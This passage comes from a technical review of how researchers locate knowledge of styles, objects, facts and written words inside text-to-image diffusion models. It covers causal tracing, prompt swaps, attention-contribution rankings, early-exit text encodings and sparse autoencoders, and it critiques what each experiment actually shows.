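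On this evidence, Basu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is localised in the text encoder and distributed in the U-Net, and they chose the encoder's first self-attention layer for their editing method, Diff-QuickFix. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) repeats this conclusion. The experiments support only the weaker claim that restoring the activations at these places can bring back a lost attribute.

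### What the copied activations contain

The U-Net result for style shows how a layer can pass the test without storing the knowledge. The first self-attention layer runs before the first cross-attention layer, so at each step it has received nothing from the prompt and can respond only to the half-finished picture. In the clean run, that picture begins to look like a Van Gogh as denoising proceeds, so copying the layer's activations at every step feeds information about the clean picture into the corrupted run. Basu and colleagues describe the layer as storing knowledge of style, but it can't be where the model turns the name "Van Gogh" into a style, because the name never reaches it directly.

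Residual blocks have a different advantage because their output includes their input, so copying it also copies what earlier layers on the main path contributed. An attention layer's output is only an addition to the running state, so copying it leaves the rest of that state corrupted. If the researchers copied each layer's output in the usual way, residual blocks would restore more than cross-attention layers even if both contained the same amount of knowledge. The U-Net's skip connections, which carry earlier results directly to the enlarging half, would still bring in corrupted information.

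This reading also fits the test in which Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption encoding with noise. All cross-attention layers after the restored layer received only noise, yet in the example pictures, restoring the residual block that had worked for objects still brought back the right object. The activations at that stage therefore already contained enough information to draw the object without further help from the text. Earlier cross-attention layers may have brought in that information, or earlier denoising steps may have already drawn the object.

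Cross-attention could therefore be essential for getting "Van Gogh" into the picture and still recover little when restored alone. This would make the tracing results consistent with the usual view of cross-attention's role, which *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises.

The single state in the text encoder also has a simple explanation. The noise hides which words the prompt contained. The encoder's first self-attention layer works directly on the word vectors, so its clean output at "Gogh" can supply the missing words to the eleven blocks that follow. Those blocks and the U-Net can then process the name as usual. This would explain why the same layer works for objects, styles, colours and actions, which all depend on identifying a word.

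Restoring an early layer also has the advantage of coming before most of the noise has spread to other tokens. In CLIP's encoder, every token after "Gogh" can draw on it, and the U-Net receives the vectors of all the tokens. Restoring "Gogh" in the tenth block doesn't remove the noise that later tokens have already picked up. Language models show peaks in the middle of the network, so an early peak isn't inevitable, but it is only weak evidence that the first layer holds knowledge about Van Gogh's brushwork.

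This result is even weaker evidence about where facts are stored. If researchers traced "the President of the United States" and found the same layer, the restored activations might only carry the information that the prompt named this office. The link from the office to a person could be in any later layer.

### The same test on newer models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues extended the tracing to newer models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). They included Stable Diffusion 2.1 and OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. They also included SD-XL and DeepFloyd, which differ more from the original. SD-XL is a larger Stable Diffusion model, while DeepFloyd takes its text vectors from the language model T5 and denoises pixels instead of a latent grid.

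The pattern did not hold in the two more distant models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. No single text-encoder state brought the attribute back in either model. The researchers traced 227 layers in SD-XL's U-Net and found only a few scattered causal ones. In DeepFloyd's U-Net, none of the 163 layers had a strong effect.

Differences between the encoders may explain part of this. In CLIP, the words before "Van Gogh" stay clean because no token can attend to later ones. In T5, every token can attend to every other, so the noise can reach the whole caption in the first block. Repairing one token then leaves the others damaged. SD-XL has two text encoders. If both receive noisy words and the researchers repair only one, the U-Net still receives corrupted vectors from the other.

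DeepFloyd's knowledge may still have a location, even though tracing found no state in the model. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues later gave selected cross-attention layers a different prompt, a method they call LocoGen, and found small sets of layers that control styles, objects and facts. Tracing may therefore have failed because it restores only one layer at a time. The single state in the original Stable Diffusion may be partly due to the design of its encoder, so other generators may not have one.

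### Redundancy and missing partners

A mathematical analysis of such experiments appeared in 2026. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare repairing a component in a corrupted run with corrupting it in a clean run. For an image generator, let $Y$ be 1 if the picture has Van Gogh's style and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{INT}=\left(Y_{\mathrm{clean}}-Y_{\mathrm{one\ corrupted}}\right)-\left(Y_{\mathrm{one\ restored}}-Y_{\mathrm{corrupted}}\right).$$

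The bracket on the left is the effect of corrupting one layer, and the bracket on the right is the effect of restoring it. Their difference, called the interaction, measures how much the layer's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

When either of two layers can supply the style on its own, restoring one scores 1 and corrupting one scores 0, so the interaction is −1. When the style requires both layers, restoring one scores 0 and corrupting one scores 1, so the interaction is +1. Restoration alone therefore can't distinguish the only source of the style from one of several copies, because both score 1. It also can't distinguish an irrelevant layer from one that works only in combination with another, because both score 0.

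The many causal layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net could each hold a copy of the same knowledge, or they could be successive points on one path. In DeepFloyd, each layer could be necessary even if restoring it alone has no visible effect. Corrupting one layer at a time in an otherwise clean run would help distinguish these cases, but neither tracing study reports such a test.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the disagreement in language models by ranking attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, with both methods. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.996. With prompts that differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in one model. They also proved that the size of the interaction is at most

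$$\lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change that the corruption causes in the component, $\delta_B$ is the change it causes in everything that bypasses the component, and the last factor measures how strongly the rest of the network curves, or departs from a straight-line response. If any of the three is zero, the two tests agree.

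None of them is likely to be small in the Stable Diffusion experiments. Random noise can move a word's vector far from that of any real word, and the U-Net feeds its output back into itself over many steps. Replacing "Van Gogh" with "Monet" would probably be less disruptive. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that the choice of corruption and the choice of metric can each change which location tracing identifies.

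Restoring several neighbouring layers together makes an effect easier to detect but locates it less precisely. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this when tracing attention or MLP layers, because each contributes too little on its own. The models in that study generate text, but the same reasoning applies to SD-XL, where one layer is a much smaller part of the U-Net than in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

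Partner layers can also be far apart. Stable Diffusion's 70 U-Net layers form 2,415 pairs, and testing every pair on all 1,344 captions would require generating more than three million pictures. Researchers also cannot just add up single-layer results. In one small language model, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disabling 26 attention heads known to perform a task did more damage than disabling all 144 heads.

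Results can also vary with the prompt's wording, which the image studies have hardly explored because their captions follow one template per attribute. In a language model, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one sentence, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. A map of Stable Diffusion made from "a photo of a vase in a room" might likewise change with "there is a vase on the shelf". The choice of method can also change the result. For memorised pictures, *Finding DoRI* reported that different pruning methods picked inconsistent sets of weights for the same image.

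### Diffusion transformers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the full procedure (adding noise to the subject and restoring one layer at a time) on a diffusion transformer. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes causal analysis of image generators as fragmented and mostly limited to isolated techniques, while language model researchers share well-developed tools. The paper's toolkit supports such experiments, but its two case studies use U-Net models.

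The closest published experiment concerns written words in pictures, such as the text on a sign. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) tested SD-XL, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, which is an MM-DiT. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to be written. They recorded the keys and values that each attention layer computed from one prompt's text, then inserted a single layer's keys and values while the model generated a picture from the other prompt. Both runs are clean, so the method doesn't corrupt the prompt with noise.

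To score the result, they used text-recognition software to read the sign, then compared the letters it found with both words. A score of 1 means the letters match completely. The score for the wrong word starts above 0.2 because even unrelated words share some letters.

| Model | Attention layers selected | Match with original word | Match with inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 3 of 70 | 0.354 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.324 |
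| DeepFloyd | 1 of 22 | 0.554 → 0.260 | 0.244 → 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 0.544 → 0.266 | 0.231 → 0.333 |

Each selected set contains less than 1% of the model's parameters. In all three models, the text on the sign matched the inserted word more closely than the original. Intervening on one layer had only a partial effect in Stable Diffusion 3, where the match with the new word reached 0.333, compared with 0.544 for the prompted word in an unmodified run.

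The measure is more direct than CLIP-Score because the software reads the word in the image. Staniszewski and colleagues avoided recognition models that also interpret the scene, because they had seen such models output words that weren't in the picture. But an image model can spell a word supplied by the prompt without knowing any facts about the world. The selected layers may only pass the letters along, and nobody has shown that a face or an artistic style would come from the same layers.

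In DeepFloyd, restoring layers after corrupting the prompt with noise revealed no strong location for visual attributes, but exchanging text activations between clean prompts revealed one layer with a large effect on written words. The two experiments used different methods and tested different kinds of knowledge, so either difference could explain the results. Testing written words with the noise method, or artistic styles with the exchange method, would separate the two explanations.

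Joint attention makes such experiments harder to interpret in an MM-DiT, because text vectors copied from the middle of a clean run can already contain information from the clean picture. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) inserted text vectors from different layers of FLUX.2 Klein. With vectors from the eighth block that keeps separate weights for text and image, the picture showed both a parking garage and the traffic cone requested in the prompt. With vectors from later layers, the background was no longer a parking garage.

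Removal tests on FLUX also differ on which layers matter. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cancelled everything that block 18 of FLUX.1 added to the image tokens, and concluded that this block adds attributes such as curly hair or the season. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) blanked the keys and values of three neighbouring attention layers at a time, using 100 ordinary captions, and found that CLIP-Score fell most for layers 1 to 3. Losing an early layer may harm almost any picture because all the later layers depend on it, whereas block 18 was tested on particular attributes. Neither experiment restored anything, so it remains unknown whether restoring a single block of FLUX could bring back a lost subject.

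## Giving chosen layers a different prompt

Causal tracing damages the prompt for the whole network and then repairs one layer. A prompt swap does less damage because it changes the prompt for only a few chosen layers. Suppose two layers receive "a painting" while all the others receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the house comes out in an ordinary style, the model depends on those two layers to produce Van Gogh's style.

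### Searching the U-Net with LocoGen

LocoGen, the method introduced in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, makes such swaps in the cross-attention layers of a U-Net. In a chosen set of layers $C'$, it computes the keys from the text vectors $c'$ of a second prompt instead of the original vectors $c$:

$$K_l=\begin{cases}c'\,W_K^{(l)} & \text{if } l\in C'\\ c\,W_K^{(l)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

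The values change in the same way. The replacement applies at every denoising step, the weights stay unchanged, and the altered image starts from the same noise as the original.

Trying every possible set of layers would take too long. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, and there are about 12 million ways to choose five of them. LocoGen therefore tries only sets of adjacent layers. For sets of $m$ layers in a model with $M$, this leaves $M-m+1$ candidates, or 66 for sets of five in SD-XL. This would miss two distant layers that work together.

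For each candidate, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues generated pictures from a list of prompts and averaged their CLIP-Scores. For styles and objects, they scored the pictures against the original prompt and chose the candidate with the lowest average, which suggests that Van Gogh's style or Snoopy has disappeared. For facts, they scored the pictures against the replacement prompt and chose the candidate with the highest average. They used the smallest $m$ that passed a threshold. A low score against the original prompt is weaker evidence than a high score against the replacement, because a swap that spoils the picture also lowers its match with the original prompt.

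The table gives the first layer of each set they found.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The sets contain two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the other models, either two or three layers for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and either three or five for SD-XL.

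The locations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney match, which Basu, Rezaei and colleagues take as a sign that locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But OpenJourney is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, so it may have inherited the locations with the weights. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and its locations for objects and facts differ by one or two layers.

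Five people then checked the swaps by eye. They saw 132 pairs of pictures, 33 for each of the four models, with the original on the left and the altered picture on the right. They rated how far the style, object or fact had changed, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The paper reports that they confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases, but it counts every rating above 1 as a confirmation. Only about 29% of the ratings were a 5, and the results varied by type of knowledge:

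| Type | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.7% | 59.2% |

In most cases, then, the swap weakened a style without removing it. The ratings compare the altered pictures only with the originals, so the evidence that a swap in other layers would have done less comes from the CLIP-Scores and from example pictures for a few prompts.

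Replacing the prompt worked best for facts, but the test covered only two prompts, "president of the united states" and "british monarch". The replacements were "Joe Biden" and "Prince Charles", so the chosen layers were given the person's name. The result shows that two of the 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 can determine whose face appears, but not how the model links an office to the person who holds it when the name isn't supplied.

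Unlike the other models, DeepFloyd has no single location for facts or for styles. The three layers starting at layer 6 control the British monarch's face, while those controlling the US president's start at layer 12. The layers for Van Gogh's style start at layer 12, and those for Monet's at layer 16. Researchers would therefore have to search again for each new prompt. The shared location in the other models is also uncertain, because so few facts were tested and a third office might have led to a different layer.

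### Why causal tracing missed these layers

Basu and colleagues traced Stable Diffusion in 2023 and concluded that its cross-attention layers were not causally important, yet LocoGen changes a style by intervening in two of those layers. Both results can be right because the experiments measure different effects.

Let $Y(a\mid b)$ be 1 if the picture has Van Gogh's style when the chosen layers work from text $a$ and all the other cross-attention layers work from text $b$, and 0 if it doesn't. Roughly, the two experiments then measure

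$$\text{tracing}=Y(\text{original}\mid\text{noise})-Y(\text{noise}\mid\text{noise}),$$

$$\text{swap}=Y(\text{original}\mid\text{original})-Y(\text{neutral}\mid\text{original}).$$

In the tracing experiment, one layer works normally while every other cross-attention layer receives a noisy version of the artist's name. Those layers may distort the picture more than one layer can correct. Tracing also copies the layer's output from the clean run, where the layer was responding to a different half-finished picture. In the swap, the rest of the network works normally, and the chosen layers respond to the picture in progress. A layer can therefore have a decisive effect in the swap but little effect when tracing restores it alone. This is the positive interaction that Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe, in which a component works only in combination with others.

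Basu, Rezaei and colleagues explain the difference as one between indirect and direct effects. Tracing measures a layer's indirect effect, the part of the noise's effect on the picture that passes through that layer. In LocoGen, the researchers change the text given to the layer and call the resulting change in the picture a direct effect. This use of the term is loose, because statisticians normally reserve it for the part of an effect that bypasses the intermediate variable, and LocoGen's change still passes through all the later layers and denoising steps.

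LocoGen can test only layers that receive text. It therefore leaves open whether self-attention layers and residual blocks matter as much as tracing suggested.

### Words written in the picture

Staniszewski and colleagues also swapped prompts, by exchanging text activations, to locate the layers that determine the word on a sign. For SD-XL and DeepFloyd, they did this one layer at a time, as LocoGen does. The table shows the layers they located and their sizes.

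| Model | Located layers | Parameters in them | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 55, 56 and 57 of 70 | 15.7 million | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd | 17 of 22 | 8.9 million | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 of 24 | 4.7 million | 0.23% |

The small shares are less surprising given that the search covered only the matrices that process text. If all 24 attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3 have equally large text matrices, those matrices make up only about 5.5% of the model. Weights elsewhere in the network may also be needed to draw letters.

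Another experiment tested whether the located layers use anything from the prompt besides the word to be written. Most of the network received one prompt, such as a sign that says "STOP", while the located layers received one with a different scene and word, such as a book cover with the text "Love". In SD-XL, the images still matched the original scene, with a CLIP similarity of 0.724 against 0.440 for the new scene. The letters were closer to the new word, with a score of 0.331 against 0.203 for the old one. The located layers therefore used the word from their prompt but not the book cover. In Stable Diffusion 3, the new word scored only slightly higher than the old one, 0.304 against 0.276, so the old word still had considerable influence.

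The same selectivity appeared when Staniszewski and colleagues replaced offensive words in 400 prompts. Giving the harmless prompt to only the three located layers removed the offensive text almost completely, as did giving it to all of SD-XL, but it changed the rest of the picture less. Structural similarity to the original picture, where 1 means identical, was 0.79 with the three layers and 0.66 with the whole model.

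In SD-XL, prompt swaps have located objects starting at layer 15, styles and facts starting at layer 45, and written words at layers 55 to 57. In DeepFloyd, one layer controls written words across a whole set of prompts, but the locations of styles and facts vary by prompt.

### Ranking the blocks of diffusion transformers

LocoGen has to generate a new batch of pictures for every candidate set of layers. Zarei and colleagues rank the blocks of a diffusion transformer with a score that they compute while the model generates pictures normally. They call it attention contribution. For text token $j$ and image position $i$ in one block, it is

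$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\left\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{O}\right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads. In head $h$, $a^h_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value, and the matrix $W_O^h$ turns this value into a change to the image vector. The formula adds up these changes and takes the length of the result. A token scores highly when image positions give it a lot of weight and its value is large. If two heads change the image vector in opposite directions, their changes cancel.

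To locate knowledge of Batman in the model, Zarei and colleagues average the scores of the tokens in "the Batman" over all image positions, several prompts and several random starts, then select the $K$ blocks with the highest averages. The score measures how much a block adds to the image from those tokens, but not whether that addition matters to the finished image. To check this, they give the selected blocks a neutral prompt and ask LLaVA whether Batman still appears.

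They built a dataset called LOCK for these tests, with paired prompts for 1,279 targets:

| Category | Targets | Prompts | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | 55,400 | a painting |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | 1,550 | a character |
| Sensitive content | 50 | 1,500 | a person |
| Celebrities | 30 | 1,350 | a person |
| Landmarks | 20 | 600 | a place |
| Animals | 40 | 2,000 | an animal |

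Styles account for 89% of the prompts. The artists' names come from the WikiArt website. GPT-4o suggested the targets in the other categories and wrote additional prompts. Every prompt names its target, so LOCK tests visual knowledge rather than factual knowledge.

The three models differ in how widely this knowledge is spread. In SANA, the highest-scoring blocks form a narrow group, whatever the category. In PixArt-α they are more scattered, though a few blocks recur. In FLUX, withholding the name from just two of the 57 blocks clearly made the pictures match copyrighted characters less closely. Characters, landmarks and celebrities disappeared from FLUX's pictures more readily than animals did, so Zarei and colleagues conclude that knowledge of animals is more spread out. Animals may also persist because a neutral prompt still asks for "an animal", and the scene it describes may suggest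 which one.

The block counts for FLUX and PixArt-α are not directly comparable. PixArt-α has separate cross-attention, so the neutral text affects only the chosen blocks. For FLUX, Zarei and colleagues ran the model with both prompts and copied text vectors from the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the original run. Each FLUX block updates the text vectors and passes them on. If nothing restores the original text, neutral text inserted at one block also reaches later blocks, and swapping two blocks could withhold the name from much of the network. Staniszewski and colleagues' method for Stable Diffusion 3 is more precise because it replaces only one layer's keys and values and lets the text vectors continue through the network.

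Even within one model, some artists' styles take more blocks to remove than others. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the styles, as measured by a network trained to compare styles. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12, while James Turrell's and Patrick Caulfield's took very few. Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks required, and it described the artists who needed few blocks as more abstract and simple and those who needed many as more detailed and textured. This description is only suggestive, because a language model can usually find some theme in a list of painters. Fame could also explain the pattern, since a model trained on thousands of Van Gogh pictures may need only a weak signal from his name to reproduce his style.

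Zarei and colleagues also compared their score with an exhaustive search over every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style measure from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six blocks chosen by attention contribution lowered it to 0.778. The chosen blocks produced about 84% of the best run's drop in CLIP similarity. Their method was about 28 times faster, which justifies the slightly weaker result. But it could use any six blocks, neighbouring or not, and still did slightly worse than the best six neighbours, so the blocks that take in most from a name are not always the ones whose loss matters most. The exhaustive search did have an advantage, because it chose its blocks using the same measures that were used to judge it.

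### Training only the located blocks

If the located blocks matter most for a subject, training only those blocks should be enough to teach the model a new subject or remove an old one. Zarei and colleagues tried both with PixArt-α.

For personalisation they followed DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs. They located the blocks for the general class "dog" and trained nine of the model's 28 blocks. Compared with a model trained on all 28, this model more closely followed new prompts such as "a [V] dog in origami style", where "[V]" is the name it has learned for that dog. Its images of other breeds, such as huskies, changed less, and its general image quality declined less. Training was also faster and used less memory.

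To remove a target such as a character or an artist's style, the researchers trained five of the model's 28 blocks to treat a prompt that names the target as if it named something more general. For example, the model learned to respond to "a photo of the Batman running" with pictures it had made from "a photo of a character running". The main test covered the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduces best. After 200 training steps, these styles were about as hard to recognise as after training the whole model, and there was less damage to other styles and general quality. Training used about 30% less memory than training the whole model, but was only 15–20% faster because every training picture must still pass through all 28 blocks.

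Staniszewski and colleagues found a similar benefit for written words. They trained SD-XL on 74,285 pictures containing text, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With LoRA on all the cross-attention layers, spelling improved faster at first, but after 20 passes through the data the pictures became less varied. With LoRA on only the three located layers, spelling kept improving and ended up better, with little loss of variety.

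All of these comparisons are with training every block or every cross-attention layer. Training fewer weights tends to leave more of a model's behaviour unchanged, whichever weights they are. Measuring how much of the benefit comes from the location of the trained blocks would require a comparison with training the same number of randomly chosen blocks.

### Newer open models

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* points out that researchers can't apply LocoGen directly to current diffusion transformers with joint attention, because its search relies on every layer receiving the same text. The paper instead used a blanking test, which picked out layers 1 to 3 in FLUX and layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

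Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TexTailor*, using Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. For 633 prompts about colours, shapes and spatial relations, they set the text vectors to zero at one block at a time. This did the most harm in roughly the first 20 blocks. In later blocks it had less effect on what the picture showed, and Li and colleagues conclude that those blocks mainly refine details. Qwen-Image was less affected, mainly producing worse results when they removed the text at its first or last few blocks.

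Li and colleagues also skipped whole blocks, which usually did less damage than removing the text at the same point, even though a skipped block contributes nothing. They take this as a sign that the models depend heavily on the text. A simpler reason may be that skipping a block leaves the text vectors intact for the next one, whereas setting them to zero can leave all the later blocks without the prompt. An early block could then appear to store a colour merely because many other blocks depend on the text that passes through it.

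Attention scores are harder to interpret in newer models such as FLUX.2, which encodes prompts with a large vision-language model. The user's words are surrounded by a fixed template of instructions and markers. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that 92% of the attention from image positions to text goes to these template tokens. An average test prompt has 33 of them and about eight content tokens. As its title suggests, the paper regards the template tokens as carriers of the prompt's meaning. Attention contribution, as Zarei and colleagues define it, counts only the tokens that name the target, so it could miss much of the information about Batman that the model gets from the text. The attention figures alone don't show how much, because a token with a large attention weight and a small value vector adds little to the image.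 Replacing all the text vectors, including those of the template, avoids the problem.

In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes, which resemble facts in that the model supplies details the prompt leaves out, such as a doctor's gender. They ran FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 on pairs of prompts with the same starting noise, copied one layer's output from one run into the other, and measured how closely the resulting picture resembled the one from the run they had copied from. A few layers had most of the influence. They concluded that, of these, the early layers set the picture's basic structure, the middle ones take up stereotyped concepts from the text, and the late ones spread those concepts across the picture. However, their measure compares whole pictures, so a layer can also rank highly because it controls pose or background.

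Swaps also work on generators that aren't diffusion models. Infinity builds a picture in ten passes, starting with a very coarse grid and adding detail each time. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended attention contribution to such models by scoring each combination of layer, pass and image position. They gave the highest-scoring 5% of these combinations a neutral prompt. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, detections of nudity fell from 211 to 55 in Infinity and from 652 to 80 in HunyuanImage-3.0.

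About 95% of the signal that the swap intercepted came from the first two passes, before the picture had any fine detail. Jiang and colleagues describe the rest of the scene as largely preserved, but in their own figures for ordinary captions, Infinity's Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 29.3 to 52.4, a considerable loss of quality. So the located positions matter for other things as well as nudity.

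### Where text enters and where knowledge is kept

A swap changes the text that a layer receives, so it most directly shows where information from the prompt enters the image. Swaps locate written words very precisely, even though the prompt supplies the word and the model needs no stored fact. A precise location for Van Gogh or Batman could likewise be the point where the name reaches the image, while later layers supply the brushwork or the costume.

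Giving layers 6 and 7 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 the text "Joe Biden" could produce a picture of Biden whether the text encoder, the value matrices or later image layers link the office of president to a face, so the swap can't show which of them does. A better test would swap one office for another, for example "the British monarch" for "the President of the United States", so that neither prompt names the person. The encoder's role would still be unclear, because the inserted vectors come from the encoder.

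The training results don't show where the knowledge is stored either. A block that receives the name "Batman" can learn to treat it as "a character", and Batman will then disappear from the images even if a later block still holds everything needed to draw him.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* raises the more basic objection that a model may determine details missing from the prompt differently from details given in it. The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, so the model has to determine it from the starting noise. The researchers tried to balance the genders in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by adding a fixed direction to the activations of a few blocks. Adding it after self-attention reduced the imbalance from 0.564 to 0.085, where zero is an even split. Adding it after cross-attention in the same blocks reduced the imbalance only to 0.365. A prompt swap would miss the self-attention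 layers, where the change was more effective, because those layers receive no text in a U-Net.

The paper also tested the prompt "a photo of the USA president", for which SD-XL usually generates Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. The researchers chose the 20 of the model's 70 self-attention layers whose activations best separated Obama from the others. Using these layers to steer 100 pictures towards Obama succeeded in 83 cases, compared with 51 for 20 random layers and 91 for all 70, though steering all 70 changed the pictures much more. Some of the pictures may have shown Obama before the steering, which would raise all three numbers.

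This experiment comes closer to testing factual knowledge than LocoGen's does, because no layer receives a name. But it tests how the model chooses among three men who have all been president, and the starting noise may determine that choice. Something else must already have narrowed the possibilities to presidents. The steering test can't locate that step, because the activations after a self-attention layer already include whatever earlier cross-attention layers added from the prompt.

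## Reading neurons, features and intermediate states

A prompt swap replaces everything a layer receives from the prompt, so it can't show whether Van Gogh's style depends on a few numbers in that layer or on all of them. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* includes a finer test of the cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that LocoGen had picked out for style.

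In this test, a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer's key or value matrix computes from a token's vector. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues collected prompts that name an artist's style and prompts with no particular style, and recorded every neuron's activation at the last subject token. For each neuron they computed a z-score, which measures how much the two groups of activations differ relative to their spread. They ranked the neurons by the size of this score and switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280 while the model generated new pictures.

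The style faded further as they switched off more neurons, and the pictures' CLIP-Score against a text such as "style of Van Gogh" fell. Image quality also fell, which they attribute to the same neurons carrying information about other visual attributes.

This removal test shows that the style depends at least partly on these neurons. It is less clear how much the choice of neurons matters, because the main comparisons are with the intact model and with a full prompt swap, not with 100 random neurons. Switching off 8% of a layer might weaken any style. The ranking also compares one artist's style with no particular style, so a high-ranking neuron could respond to painting in general rather than to Van Gogh.

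### Pictures from unfinished text vectors

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, looked inside the text encoder by stopping it early. They took the vectors of all tokens after layer $l$, applied the encoder's final normalisation and gave the result to the unchanged image network:

$$I_l=\mathrm{Diff}\left(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^{l})\right).$$

Here $h^l$ is the set of token vectors after layer $l$, $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the normalisation that usually follows the last layer, and $I_l$ is the resulting image. The normalisation puts the vectors on the scale that cross-attention normally receives. A trained translator between layers could do the same, but it might add information that the vectors don't contain.

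The experiments covered the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 24 layers, and the T5 encoder of DeepFloyd, which has 25. For each prompt, the researchers generated pictures from every fourth layer with four different random starts. Ten human annotators and GPT-4V answered roughly 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether the animal in the prompt appears. The main results include only prompts for which the complete model generated a correct picture.

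Common animals such as kangaroos became recognisable as early as layer 8 in T5. Uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly became recognisable only in the top layers. The researchers used visits to an animal's Wikipedia page to estimate how common it was in the training data, and confirmed the split between common and uncommon animals by counting species names in a large set of image captions.

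For rare animals, pictures from successive layers of the T5 encoder tended to show some animal, then a mammal or bird of roughly the right kind, and then the species. With the CLIP encoder, the first meaningful picture usually already resembled the final animal, and later layers refined it. For 30 celebrities, the pictures showed a person first, then the right hair and clothing, and a recognisable face only in the last layers.

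Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, in contrast to work on language models that locates facts in particular layers. A successful picture is good evidence that a layer's output contains enough information for the image network to draw the animal. A failed picture is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the image network was trained only on the encoder's final output. Layer 8 might already distinguish a dik-dik from other antelopes, but in a form the image network can't use. Some of the apparent gradual retrieval could therefore be the encoder gradually converting information it has already retrieved into a usable form.

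Even so, the results cast doubt on what causal tracing seemed to suggest, that CLIP's first self-attention layer holds a subject's appearance. Stopping the encoder early doesn't produce a celebrity's face, which fits the simpler explanation that restoring this layer only supplies the missing word.

When the full model failed on a simple prompt about coloured objects or spatial relations, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture about 80% of the time. This rarely happened with prompts about unfamiliar animals or famous people, presumably because the model didn't have the knowledge at all.

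All the celebrity prompts named the person. The same method could test a fact directly with a prompt such as "the President of the United States". If pictures from the middle layers showed a generic politician and pictures from the last layers showed a particular president, the later layers of the encoder would probably be helping to link the office to the person.

### Splitting activations into features

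One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for locating knowledge. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of directions, called features, that are usually easier to interpret:

$$h\approx\sum_{\rho=1}^{n} s_\rho f_\rho ,\qquad \text{with most } s_\rho=0 .$$

The vector $h$ comes from one position in the image, $f_\rho$ is a feature and $s_\rho$ is its strength at that position. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying $h$ by a matrix and, in a common version, keeping only the $k$ largest results. A decoder multiplies each feature by its strength and adds the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that this sum is close to $h$. Researchers interpret a feature only after training, by looking at the image regions where it is strongest. They test the interpretation by adding a multiple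 of $f_\rho$ to the activations while the model generates a picture.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a version of SD-XL that can produce an image in one to four steps. They chose the four transformer blocks with the greatest effect on the image from the 11 in the U-Net that receive text. They trained autoencoders on what each of these four blocks adds to the running state, using 384 million vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts. Their best autoencoders have 5,120 features per block, of which 160 can be active at one position.

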